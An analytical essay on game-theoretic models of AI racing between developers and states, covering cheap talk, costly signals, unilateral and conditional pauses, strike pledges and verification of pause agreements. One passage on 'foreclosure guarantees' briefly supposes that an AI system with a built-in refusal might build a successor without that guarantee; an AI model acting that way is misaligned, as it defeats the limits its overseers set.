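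An exchange of Dove messages builds trust because fairly tough countries don't send them. Without messages, fairly tough countries arm because they fear the few very tough countries that always arm, and the many normal countries, which arm only reluctantly, then arm because they fear both. Once the fairly tough countries have identified themselves, a normal country that receives a Dove message has only the very tough ones to worry about.

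With the original numbers, 19% of countries are very tough, 17% fairly tough and 64% normal under Baliga and Sjöström's equations. Neither side arms in about 44% of pairings, whereas without messages both sides always arm. If μ falls to 0.4, so that only 0.5% of countries always arm, the share of pairings in which neither side arms rises to about 73%. It approaches 100% as the proportion of countries that always arm approaches zero. The arrangement stops working once μ passes about 6, when 7.6% of countries would always arm. In the pooling example, half of the developers were determined racers, which is far too many for this kind of talk to work.

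Baliga and Sjöström show that whenever talk prevents any arms races, very tough countries must sometimes arm against normal ones that trusted them. This is because very tough countries always arm and will not reveal that they are tough. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is Hitler, who signed treaties he did not intend to respect.

For AI developers, this means that a promise to slow could come from those most or least willing to do so, while a developer that talks tough might be ready to match its rival. But both sides have to interpret the messages the same way. If they ignore the messages, both arm as before. It is hard to imagine two AI companies treating an exchange of threats as a reason to slow, so the model is more useful as evidence that non-binding talk can help than as a guide to what developers should say.

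### How well the assumptions fit AI

The model's assumption that every country prefers its rival to hold back fits AI well, since a developer that means to race will usually want its rivals to slow. The assumption that determined racers are rare is much less certain. People who expect the first developer of very advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage think μ is large, and messages cannot persuade anyone who believes this about the rival.

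Baliga and Sjöström also assume in their 2004 paper that nobody would stay unarmed against an armed rival. Some developers or states may think racing is so dangerous that they would slow down whatever their rivals did, as both states do in Roussel and colleagues' model when a catastrophe would be bad enough. If rivals think this is possible, fear should spread less far.

The costs in the model are independent, so a country can't infer its rival's reluctance to arm from its own. This assumption is reasonable for costs that come from domestic politics or a leader's personality. But AI developers read much of the same research and test similar systems, so an alarming result could make all of them more cautious at once. Baliga and Sjöström cite later work suggesting that the spiral would still occur under a shared influence like this, as long as enough private variation remained.

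The paper assumes that a country's private cost counts equally whether or not its rival arms, and concedes that this is a real restriction. The assumption fits AI poorly if the danger depends mainly on whichever developer is ahead. A frightened developer can avoid much of the danger by slowing alongside its rival, but slowing alone may achieve little. The most frightened developers might then be good partners for a joint slowdown and still race against a rival that won't slow down.

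The model also treats each country as a single actor making a single choice, but AI developers change their pace continually, and their staff, boards and investors may want different things.

### How a third party can provoke a race

People outside the negotiation can also send messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoffs. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) add an "extremist" who makes a public statement before the two sides choose. The extremist may be a hawk or a dove. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* gives the examples of an intelligence service that wants its own government to move troops and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

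Baliga and Sjöström explain the hawkish case in their 2011 chapter. The extremist wants its own country to arm and knows its leader's cost of arming, which the rival country does not know. It makes a provocative statement only when the leader is wavering, since a leader already set on arming needs no encouragement and a very reluctant one would not respond. The rival infers from the statement that the leader is wavering and will now arm, so the rival becomes more likely to arm as well. The leader expects this and arms.

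The extremist's silence is alarming too, because it may mean that the leader has already decided to arm. In the version of the model with costs from 0 to 120, each side arms 17% of the time when there is no extremist. With an extremist, the rate rises to about 70% for the extremist's own country and 59% for the rival. Even when the extremist stays silent, the rival arms about half the time. Both countries would be better off if they both ignored the extremist, but neither can safely do so while it expects the other to react.

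The hawkish extremist succeeds because each side is more inclined to arm when it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. Baliga and Sjöström find that the extremist cannot do this when each side would back down from an aggressive rival. In an AI stag hunt, an investor or official with inside knowledge of a developer might similarly alarm a rival that would otherwise have slowed, by saying publicly that the developer was about to press ahead. This research leaves open whether the two sides could undo the damage by exchanging messages of their own.

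### When knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) finds that a disaster is often more likely when developers know how far ahead their rivals are. Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *R* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team's safety level is the probability that the AI works, and if it fails, everyone suffers a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is called "enmity".

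If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Any more safety would give the rival a reason to cut corners and overtake the leader. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. A reckless winner then emerges only when both teams are weak. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

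| Enmity and range of capability | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *R* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *R* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Full information is more dangerous than private information in the first row because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. In the second row, where capabilities vary less and each team minds losing less, full information is safer. In both rows, the safest case is the one where neither team knows either team's capability, but developers can't realistically be ignorant of their own models' capabilities.

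Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, while at very high *m* any lead guarantees victory.

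When capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut back on safety. In an example with high enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness, *m*, is above 6. When *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and the way forward is clear. Much of frontier AI development fits that description, so revealing capabilities could plausibly increase the danger between developers that are nearly level.

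They illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that the two space programmes were close, and the Americans launched their own satellite four months later. The Soviet leadership also exaggerated its missile progress without demonstrating it. American planners thought they were far behind and built quickly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The missile case shows the danger of false information more than of missing information. The speed of both races also had causes that the model omits.

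A large known gap between rivals does not always make a race safer. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Learning a rival's position is therefore most likely to increase risk-taking when the two are close, a small lead would probably decide the race, and each would hate to see the other win.

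A promise to be careful would not solve the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose two equally capable teams at full enmity promise each other complete safety. If both keep the promise, each has an even chance of winning and gets 0.5 on average. If one secretly reduces its safety to 0.99, it is certain to win and gets 0.99, so the promise is not self-committing. If both teams keep reasoning this way, they end up taking no precautions at all.

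The teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to what a rival does afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more favourable conclusion about openness because their firms can respond. When firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can build a lead before its rival notices. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and new capabilities stay hidden for six months, the cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. Disclosing internal progress earlier shrinks that lead and makes joint restraint easier to sustain.

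## Slowing first compared with promising to follow

A developer determined to race can make the same promises as one that would slow down if its rivals did, so a developer that wants its rival's trust might do better to make a sacrifice. Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. An AI developer could cancel an order for chips, deposit money with a third party, or slow down before anyone else does.

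### Paying for trust in advance

Suppose developer A publicly destroys some money and then promises to slow, and developer B will slow if it believes the promise. B's trust is worth 2 to A if A is a conditional cooperator and 3 if A is a determined racer, so destroying enough money to deter a racer would also deter a cooperator. If A destroyed 2.5, B should conclude that A planned to race, because only a racer would gain from doing so.

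*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reaches the same result for states. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, so it will accept any cost a restrained state would, as long as the cost doesn't depend on what the state does later. This holds whether the state bears the cost at once (a "sunk cost") or over many years (an "installment cost"), such as the upkeep of a military base abroad.

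### Staking a forfeit

A forfeit is something of value that a party loses only if it breaks its promise. Suppose A deposits an amount *F* with a trustee, who keeps it if A races while B slows. A determined racer now gets 5 − *F* by breaking its promise and 4 by keeping it, so any forfeit above 1 removes the gain from breaking it. A conditional cooperator risks nothing, because it prefers to slow when its rival slows.

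Both kinds of developer would accept these terms, so B still cannot tell which kind A is. This matters less now, because both kinds want to keep the promise if B slows. Similarly, in Patell and Guest's formal model, aggressive and restrained states both make and keep the promise if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

A forfeit just above 1 still leaves the racer needing a lot of confidence in B. With a forfeit of 1.5, its payoff from racing while B slows falls to 3.5. The game is then a stag hunt, and the racer should slow only if it is at least 80% confident that B will too. A forfeit of 2 lowers the required confidence to two thirds, and a forfeit of 3 lowers it to one half. At 3, a racer that deceives B into slowing gets only 2, the same as if both had raced, so it has nothing to gain from a false promise and Aumann's objection no longer applies.

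The terms of the forfeit matter as well as its size. If the trustee keeps the money whenever A races, even in response to B's racing, a forfeit above 2 makes A slow down whatever B does. If B is determined to race, it could exploit this and collect 5. The forfeit must also be larger if A might cheat undetected. When B has only an even chance of discovering a breach, the forfeit must exceed 2 to outweigh the same gain of 1.

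A public promise puts the speaker's reputation at risk in much the same way, a mechanism international relations scholars call "tying hands". The amount at risk is harder to judge because it depends on how much customers, staff and governments would mind a broken promise.

### Kydd's theory of reassurance

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a later book, the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how two sides that distrust each other can find out whether cooperation is safe. In his theory, a state that wants to cooperate takes a limited step that would hurt it somewhat if the other side took advantage. The step must be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk, but large enough that an untrustworthy one would rather not take it. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War, when Soviet concessions under Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded Western leaders that Soviet aims had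 changed. The unilateral nuclear cuts that Washington and Moscow announced in 1991 also fit the pattern.

The running game shows why slowing first can succeed where burning money fails. Suppose the two developers play it twice, choosing at the same time in each round, and the early round is worth a fraction *s* of the later one. Suppose also that 40% of developers are conditional cooperators. If they slow in the early round and determined racers do not, each side learns which type the other is, and two conditional cooperators can slow together in the later round.

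A conditional cooperator that slows early loses 0.8*s* on average in the first round and gains 0.8 in the second. A determined racer that imitates it loses 1.6*s* and gains 1.2. The racer loses more because, whenever the other side slows too, the racer gives up a chance to exploit it, while the cooperator gets the outcome it likes best. A conditional cooperator will therefore slow early if *s* is below 1, and a determined racer will refuse if *s* is above 0.75.

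That range is narrow, and it requires a large step. With these payoffs, a step worth a tenth of what comes later would not distinguish cooperators from racers, because every racer would copy it. If fewer than about 29% of developers were conditional cooperators, no step would separate the two kinds, because any step large enough to deter racers would also be too risky for cooperators.

The calculation also assumes that the rival might slow at the same time. If A slows alone while B is certain to keep racing, both kinds of developer get 0 instead of 2, so they lose the same amount and the step has the same weakness as burned money. Slowing can still be informative if determined racers mind falling behind more than conditional cooperators do, which seems likely for a company that cares mainly about winning. Suppose a racer loses 4 rather than 2 by falling behind. By slowing alone for a fraction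 *s*, the racer then loses 4*s* to gain at most 3, and the cooperator loses 2*s* to gain at most 2. The step again separates them if *s* is between 0.75 and 1.

### When a partial slowdown counts as a signal

A partial slowdown fits Kydd's theory when rivals can see it and the developer would lose significant ground if they ignored it. Some of the steps offered in late 2026 were small by that standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to experimenting with a 14-day waiting period before it uses a much more capable new model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. The group also estimated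 that delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought this a slight underestimate.

These steps may be useful practice, but rivals have little reason to infer much from a six-week delay, even though it sounds like a sacrifice. A determined racer could accept losing three days if its rivals relaxed as a result.

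A rival also has to work out why the developer took the step. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A delay that a developer needed anyway, because its chips were late or its model was failing tests, is weak evidence of whether it would slow for a rival's sake. A developer that wants credit for restraint would do best to choose a step with no other plausible explanation and announce it beforehand.

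### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines costly signals in more detail than most writing on AI, but it concerns a promise about how AI is used rather than how fast it is developed. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that fear of American AI does not lead one of them to start a war. A country could keep that promise without slowing down, or slow down and still misuse whatever lead it had.

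Two problems make this promise especially hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem, is that penalties which seem large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made overwhelmingly rich and strong. The second, the "type shift" problem, is that leaders and their aims change, so a sincere promise from today's government may not bind a future one.

They consider two ways of dealing with these problems. One is costly signals, which include sunk costs, installment costs, tied hands and "reducible costs", which a state incurs in advance and recovers if it keeps its word. The other, a "foreclosure guarantee", goes further by making the forbidden act impossible or nearly so, for example by building AI systems that cannot design certain weapons or will always refuse to. If adversaries were sure of such a guarantee, it would reassure them completely. But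 nobody knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and adversaries would have to rule out secret systems. A system with the guarantee might also help invent ordinary weapons, or build a successor without the guarantee.

Patell and Guest assess these measures:

| Measure | How it could reassure an adversary | Patell and Guest's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained diplomacy | Gives repeated evidence of American aims | Supports costlier measures but is too weak alone |
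| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Models would tend to refuse to help attack other countries | A useful signal even if people could get round it; a full guarantee is far off |
| Limits built into AI chips | Keep models from acquiring the most threatening abilities | May take several years, and general research skill could still yield weapons |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Suggests restrained preferences | Probably weak alone |
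| Strict rules for government use of AI | Make misuse slower and more embarrassing | Adds a minor cost to breaking the promise |
| More oversight of secret AI-derived weapons | Lets more of Congress see what exists | Could reassure, or could alarm adversaries by hinting that such weapons are coming |
| Stronger congressional control over war | Raises the political price of a surprise attack | Helps if the law also covers brief, unmanned and covert attacks |
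| Escrow | A third party holds assets and keeps them if the United States breaks its word | Among the more promising signals, but the sum may be too small and the United States might seize it back |
| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | Rule out their use in a first strike | Must form a large part of the arsenal and be hard to deceive |
| Automatic damage to American systems after a first strike | Punishes the attacker without anyone having to decide to | Has a partial precedent in UN sanctions on Iran, but a false alarm could be disastrous |

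They conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough, though several together might be. If an adversary is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use that advantage, reassuring the adversary may require both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. An adversary unsure of either point needs less persuading. The reassurance may only need to last until the adversary catches up.

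Some of this pessimism should not apply to promises to slow down. A developer that breaks such a promise typically gains a lead of a few months, after which rivals can still retaliate and a trustee can still keep the developer's deposit. The power shift problem applies fully only if those few months decide the race.

To solve the problem of when to return money held in escrow, they suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. This idea would suit a promise to slow down even better than its original purpose, because losing the chips would both punish the United States for cheating and take away part of what it needed to race.

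### The dispute over stopping alone

In November 2026, a dispute broke out over whether a worried developer should simply stop. The writer Scott Alexander had published the essay *Against SURA*, in which SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies, their employees or whole countries stop with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

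Alexander favors a joint pause. In an earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he mocks an opponent of pausing who keeps attacking a unilateral pause when the other speaker has proposed that America and China slow down together. His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. His second, according to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the companies most worried about losing control of AI. If both fail, he wants those companies to stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety. He compares stopping alone to giving up nuclear weapons while one's enemies keep theirs.

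Alexander's objection to an unconditional stop is good under the payoffs in the running game. If B can see that A has stopped for good, A gets 4 when B is a conditional cooperator and 0 when B is a determined racer. Racing gives A 2 either way, so stopping is better only if B is more than 50% likely to be a conditional cooperator.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose an easy target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company moves staff to alignment research and products instead of laying them off. If others do not follow, it resumes training. This is the promise "we will first, and continue if you follow".

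A short trial pause requires far less confidence that B will join than the two-thirds needed when both sides must choose at once. Suppose A pauses for one month of a year while B keeps racing, and A gets nothing for that month. If B then joins, the other eleven months are worth 4 a year to A instead of 2. The trial is worthwhile if it has more than a 9% chance of getting B to join. For a three-month trial the figure is 33%, and a six-month trial only breaks even if B is certain to join.

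The threat to resume also gives a determined racer a reason to join. If A had stopped for good, the racer would get 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If A will resume unless the racer slows too, the racer can expect only 2 from racing, but still 4 from slowing. The racer may still cheat later, so the arrangement lasts only if A can detect cheating quickly.

The most serious objection to a limited pause is that the developer may resume in a worse position. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a unilateral slowdown could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers pressed ahead. *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post by the economics blogger Nicholas Decker sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, explains that companies need a lead to take safety measures such as close monitoring and delays, so if the leaders paused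 and the others caught up, everyone would take more risks.

In the example, if a failed trial leaves A with 1.5 a year afterwards instead of 2, the chance of B joining has to exceed 27% rather than 9% to justify a one-month pause. Limited pauses still look reasonable on these numbers, but they suit a developer with a comfortable lead better than one that is barely ahead.

The size of the lead depends on the rival. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that American companies could pause for a month without much risk of losing their lead over China, so at first they would need to coordinate only with one another. A reader replied that a leading Chinese model released in late October 2026 scored about as well on a combined index of benchmarks as an American model had in late April. A one-month pause would not erase a six-month gap. The gaps between American companies are much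 smaller, so the danger Decker describes is more serious among them.

Irving also denies that a conditional pause is strictly easier to obtain than a unilateral one. A company that promises to pause if others do has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence. A company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, without negotiating a definition that fits everybody.

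He is right that a promise to follow can be harder to carry out, even though it is safer to make. But under his plan, the company still has to make a similar judgement at the end of the trial, about whether the others have really followed. His plan's advantage is that the company restrains itself while the evidence is unclear, whereas under "we will if you will" it would race.

The AI Futures Project proposes much the same sequence for countries. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume, going only as fast as it must to stay ahead. The pause would be a stronger signal than an offer to talk, because it would use up part of the US lead. China would still have to judge whether the United States was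 willing to slow for longer or had paused only because it could spare the time.

Other critics object to Alexander's fallback plan for companies if there is no joint pause. As Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the safety-minded companies would widen their lead, pause together at the critical moment, and release a safer AI just before the others catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts in practice to the openly nationalistic case for racing, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". He prefers rules that would work well if everyone followed them.

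The game supports his concern. If both sides adopt the fallback, both race and get a payoff of 2. A company that plans to race now and pause later also looks the same as one that never intends to pause, so its rivals have no reason to trust it until it does. It would also have to stop when its lead was most valuable. In the reply Pace quotes, Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause.

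Mowshowitz thinks the two camps are closer than they appear. He grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well not happen and somebody should prepare for that. But he doubts moderate pressure on companies to stop would ruin those preparations, and expects it would probably help them. He also holds that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, which is a moral claim that comparing payoffs cannot settle.

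Part of the disagreement is about how much good it does for one developer to stop alone. In Alexander's disarmament analogy, a country that gives up its weapons leaves itself exposed while its enemies remain as dangerous as before. Pace answers with other analogies, including a militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and then hand power back. The militia's plot is itself a danger. The running game builds in Alexander's view by assuming that the accident risk is the same whether one developer races or both do. If each additional racer instead adds to the danger, slowing alone is worth more than 0, and once it is worth more than 2, a developer should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

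### A strike that begins only when enough people sign

Employees could also try to slow AI without waiting for their companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in 2026, would have researchers pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier developer signed the same pledge. The seven suggested developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

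This is an assurance contract, an agreement that takes effect only once enough people have joined. Crowdfunding sites use the same device when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. Signing such a contract is a greater commitment than signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing development but promised nothing about their own work.

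An assurance contract removes the fear of slowing alone. In the stag hunt, someone who signs gets 2 if too few others sign, because everyone carries on as before, and 4 if enough sign and all keep their word. Nobody gets the 0 that comes from slowing alone, so a conditional cooperator can sign without being two-thirds confident in anyone. The contract also keeps two rivals from each waiting for the other to go first, because all the promises take effect at once.

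To protect signers from their employers, a website would check where they worked but keep their names secret until the pledge took effect. In the meantime it would publish the number of signers at each developer, with the developers' names removed. According to the proposal, these totals would be useful even if the strike never happened, because they would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice. The proposal also acknowledges that there is probably no completely safe way to verify a work email address, so signing carries some risk from the start.

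The contract does less to discourage researchers from leaving the sacrifice to others. A researcher who expects enough colleagues to sign anyway can keep their salary and still benefit from a slower race. Once the pledge takes effect and the website publishes signers' names, only embarrassment would pressure them to walk out. The proposal also lets people withdraw if their circumstances change, and the public totals would show when the threshold was close. Nervous signers could therefore withdraw just before the pledge took effect, and employers could see a strike coming.

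Requiring enough signatures everywhere gives each developer's staff a veto. If each of the seven developers had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it 21% of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise this to 33%, but Western researchers might then refuse to sign. According to the proposal, Chinese researchers would probably face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. Many researchers in America would risk their right to stay, because holders of some work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

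Abu Baker suggests a shorter strike, of two weeks to a month, during which researchers would lobby for an international agreement. Each striker would give up less, though the strike would also slow development less.

Neither plan specifies how many people it would take to slow a company. The pledge leaves *N* blank, and a strike by fifty people might barely affect a developer with thousands of staff. One commenter on the pledge argued that progress may come to depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that the time in which a walkout could have a major effect may be running out.

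## What verification adds to a promise

Trial pauses, forfeits and threats to resume racing all depend on each side knowing what the other is doing. Verification is any process that provides this knowledge, from counting the chips in a data centre to having outside auditors work inside a company. It lets a rival see the other side slow down before having to respond, and it shortens the time in which a side can benefit from cheating. It also makes a threat to resume racing more believable, because the side making the threat would learn of a breach while it could still act.

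In the stag hunt, a developer that has already seen its rival slow does not need to trust it, but real monitoring takes time. Suppose two developers play for a year, earn the usual payoffs in proportion to time, and each learn after *d* months what the other has been doing. If either has been racing, both race for the rest of the year. Before slowing, a conditional cooperator then needs to be at least 2*d*/(24 + *d*) confident that its rival will slow too. This threshold is two thirds, as before, if the developers learn nothing until the end of the year, 40% if they learn after six months, and 8% if they learn after one month.

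### How long a cheater has to stay hidden

Fast detection can give a party determined to race a reason not to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* models this with two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly races while the other waits, the racer gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

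The four payoffs follow from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth 4, which the two split evenly unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The paper does not calibrate these values, because no evidence exists on what survival or control is worth to a government. Its results show how the parts of an agreement fit together, and the dates below are not forecasts.

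A rough calculation shows why detection need not be quick. Say that a cheater earns at the rate of 3.2 until its rival finds out and 1.0 afterwards. If it stays hidden for a fraction *f* of the pause, it averages

3.2*f* + 1.0(1 − *f*) = 1.0 + 2.2*f*.

Cheating averages more than the 2.5 from keeping the agreement only if *f* is above 15/22. In a 36-month pause, the cheater would have to stay hidden for more than about 24.5 months. A country that expected its rival to find out after a year would average only 1.73 by cheating, so it would do better to comply. The threshold is nearly the same in the prisoner's dilemma between developers used in earlier sections, where cheating has to stay hidden for more than two thirds of the time to be worthwhile.

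In this version, the gains from cheating arrive steadily and stop on discovery. That fits a company that wins some extra customers each month, but it fits a secret AI project poorly. Such a project may bring very little gain until it overtakes the other side, and discovery after that may come too late to undo anything.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In the paper's model, the outcome depends on whether the leader discovers a breach before the follower catches up. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. At first, about four fifths of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

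Monitoring finds proof of cheating at random times, on average *m* times a month. If proof arrives in time, the leader restarts and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheater keeps its 3.2. The chance of escaping detection for *w* months is e^(−*mw*), and cheating stops being worthwhile once that chance falls to 15/22. This is the same fraction as in the rough calculation, but there it was a share of the pause and here it is a probability.

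With 12 months to respond, the required rate is only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project, and would have a 32% chance of finding it in time. This is enough to remove the expected profit from cheating, but a government worried about its survival might want a much higher chance of detection. Cutting a cheater's chance of success from 68% to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. In the example neither country would pay for that, because it would cost more than three times what each gains from having an agreement.

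The cost of monitoring also limits how long the agreement can last. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts late in the pause therefore catches up faster than one that starts early, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. In the model, governments review the agreement at set dates and decide each time whether it is still worth keeping.

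| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections that would keep the other from cheating. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. A treaty that promised to detect any breach within a year would fail even sooner. If the follower began cheating at month 12 and inspectors detected it ten months later, they would have met the one-year target, but the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month.

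The date moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
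| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring in effect keeps the pause in place until its scheduled end, because after month 31.8 a secret project could not catch up before the restart. Shared safety research makes joint restraint safer and so more valuable, which leaves less to gain from cheating and more to spend on inspectors. Each month the leader takes to respond by restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

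The results for similar rivals are the most worrying for AI companies. A follower with the leader's computing power but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost the two would never reach an agreement, but at half that cost they could start one. The leading American developers are much closer to one another than the United States and China are in the main example. A promise between these developers would probably need faster checks than one between the two countries, unless a short lead is worth less to a company than to a state.

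### When a threat to restart is believable

Discovery deters a cheater only if the other side would act on it. In the example, a leader that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it restarts. Verification lets the leader learn of the breach while restarting can still restore its position, but it doesn't create the preference for restarting. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites a 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that made a similar distinction between collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

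Better inspections cannot help when restarting would be too dangerous. In the paper's high-risk scenario, no amount of monitoring deters the follower for the first six months because the leader's threat to restart is not yet believable. The agreement is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the threat works from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries would abandon the agreement almost at once.

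Cheating by the follower is decisive only if being overtaken during the pause is itself a disaster. By the paper's calculations, a follower that cheated undetected from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. If growing computing power shortens that period too, the agreement may last only until month 12.4.

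The model also assumes that findings are always true and that both sides accept them. A false alarm could restart a race that neither side wanted. The model leaves out the danger that inspections reveal military or commercial secrets, which some arms control scholars think is a main reason such treaties are rare.

Enough monitoring removes the profit from cheating on a partner that complies, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt. Both countries racing is still an equilibrium, but a promise that would have been worthless without inspectors can now help, because the country making it would want to keep it if the other side believed it.

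### Which limits inspectors could check

The cost of monitoring and how soon it could begin depend on what the two sides agree to limit. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assess ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether tests of a model are genuine. They assume that well-resourced states would try to cheat.

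| What a treaty might cover | Way of checking | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI chips | Inspectors count chips in data centres and install cameras | At once, if governments grant access |
| Location of AI chips | Chips report roughly where they are | After improvements in chip security |
| Size of training runs | Data centres keep records of chip use, and inspectors re-run part of the work | After both sides build computing facilities they trust |
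| Size of training runs | Slow data links between groups of chips, which allow them to answer users but not to train a large model together | Probably with minor changes to existing technology |
| Size of training runs | A secure processor beside each AI chip checks what it is doing | One version might take under two years to design and test, and could then go onto existing chips |
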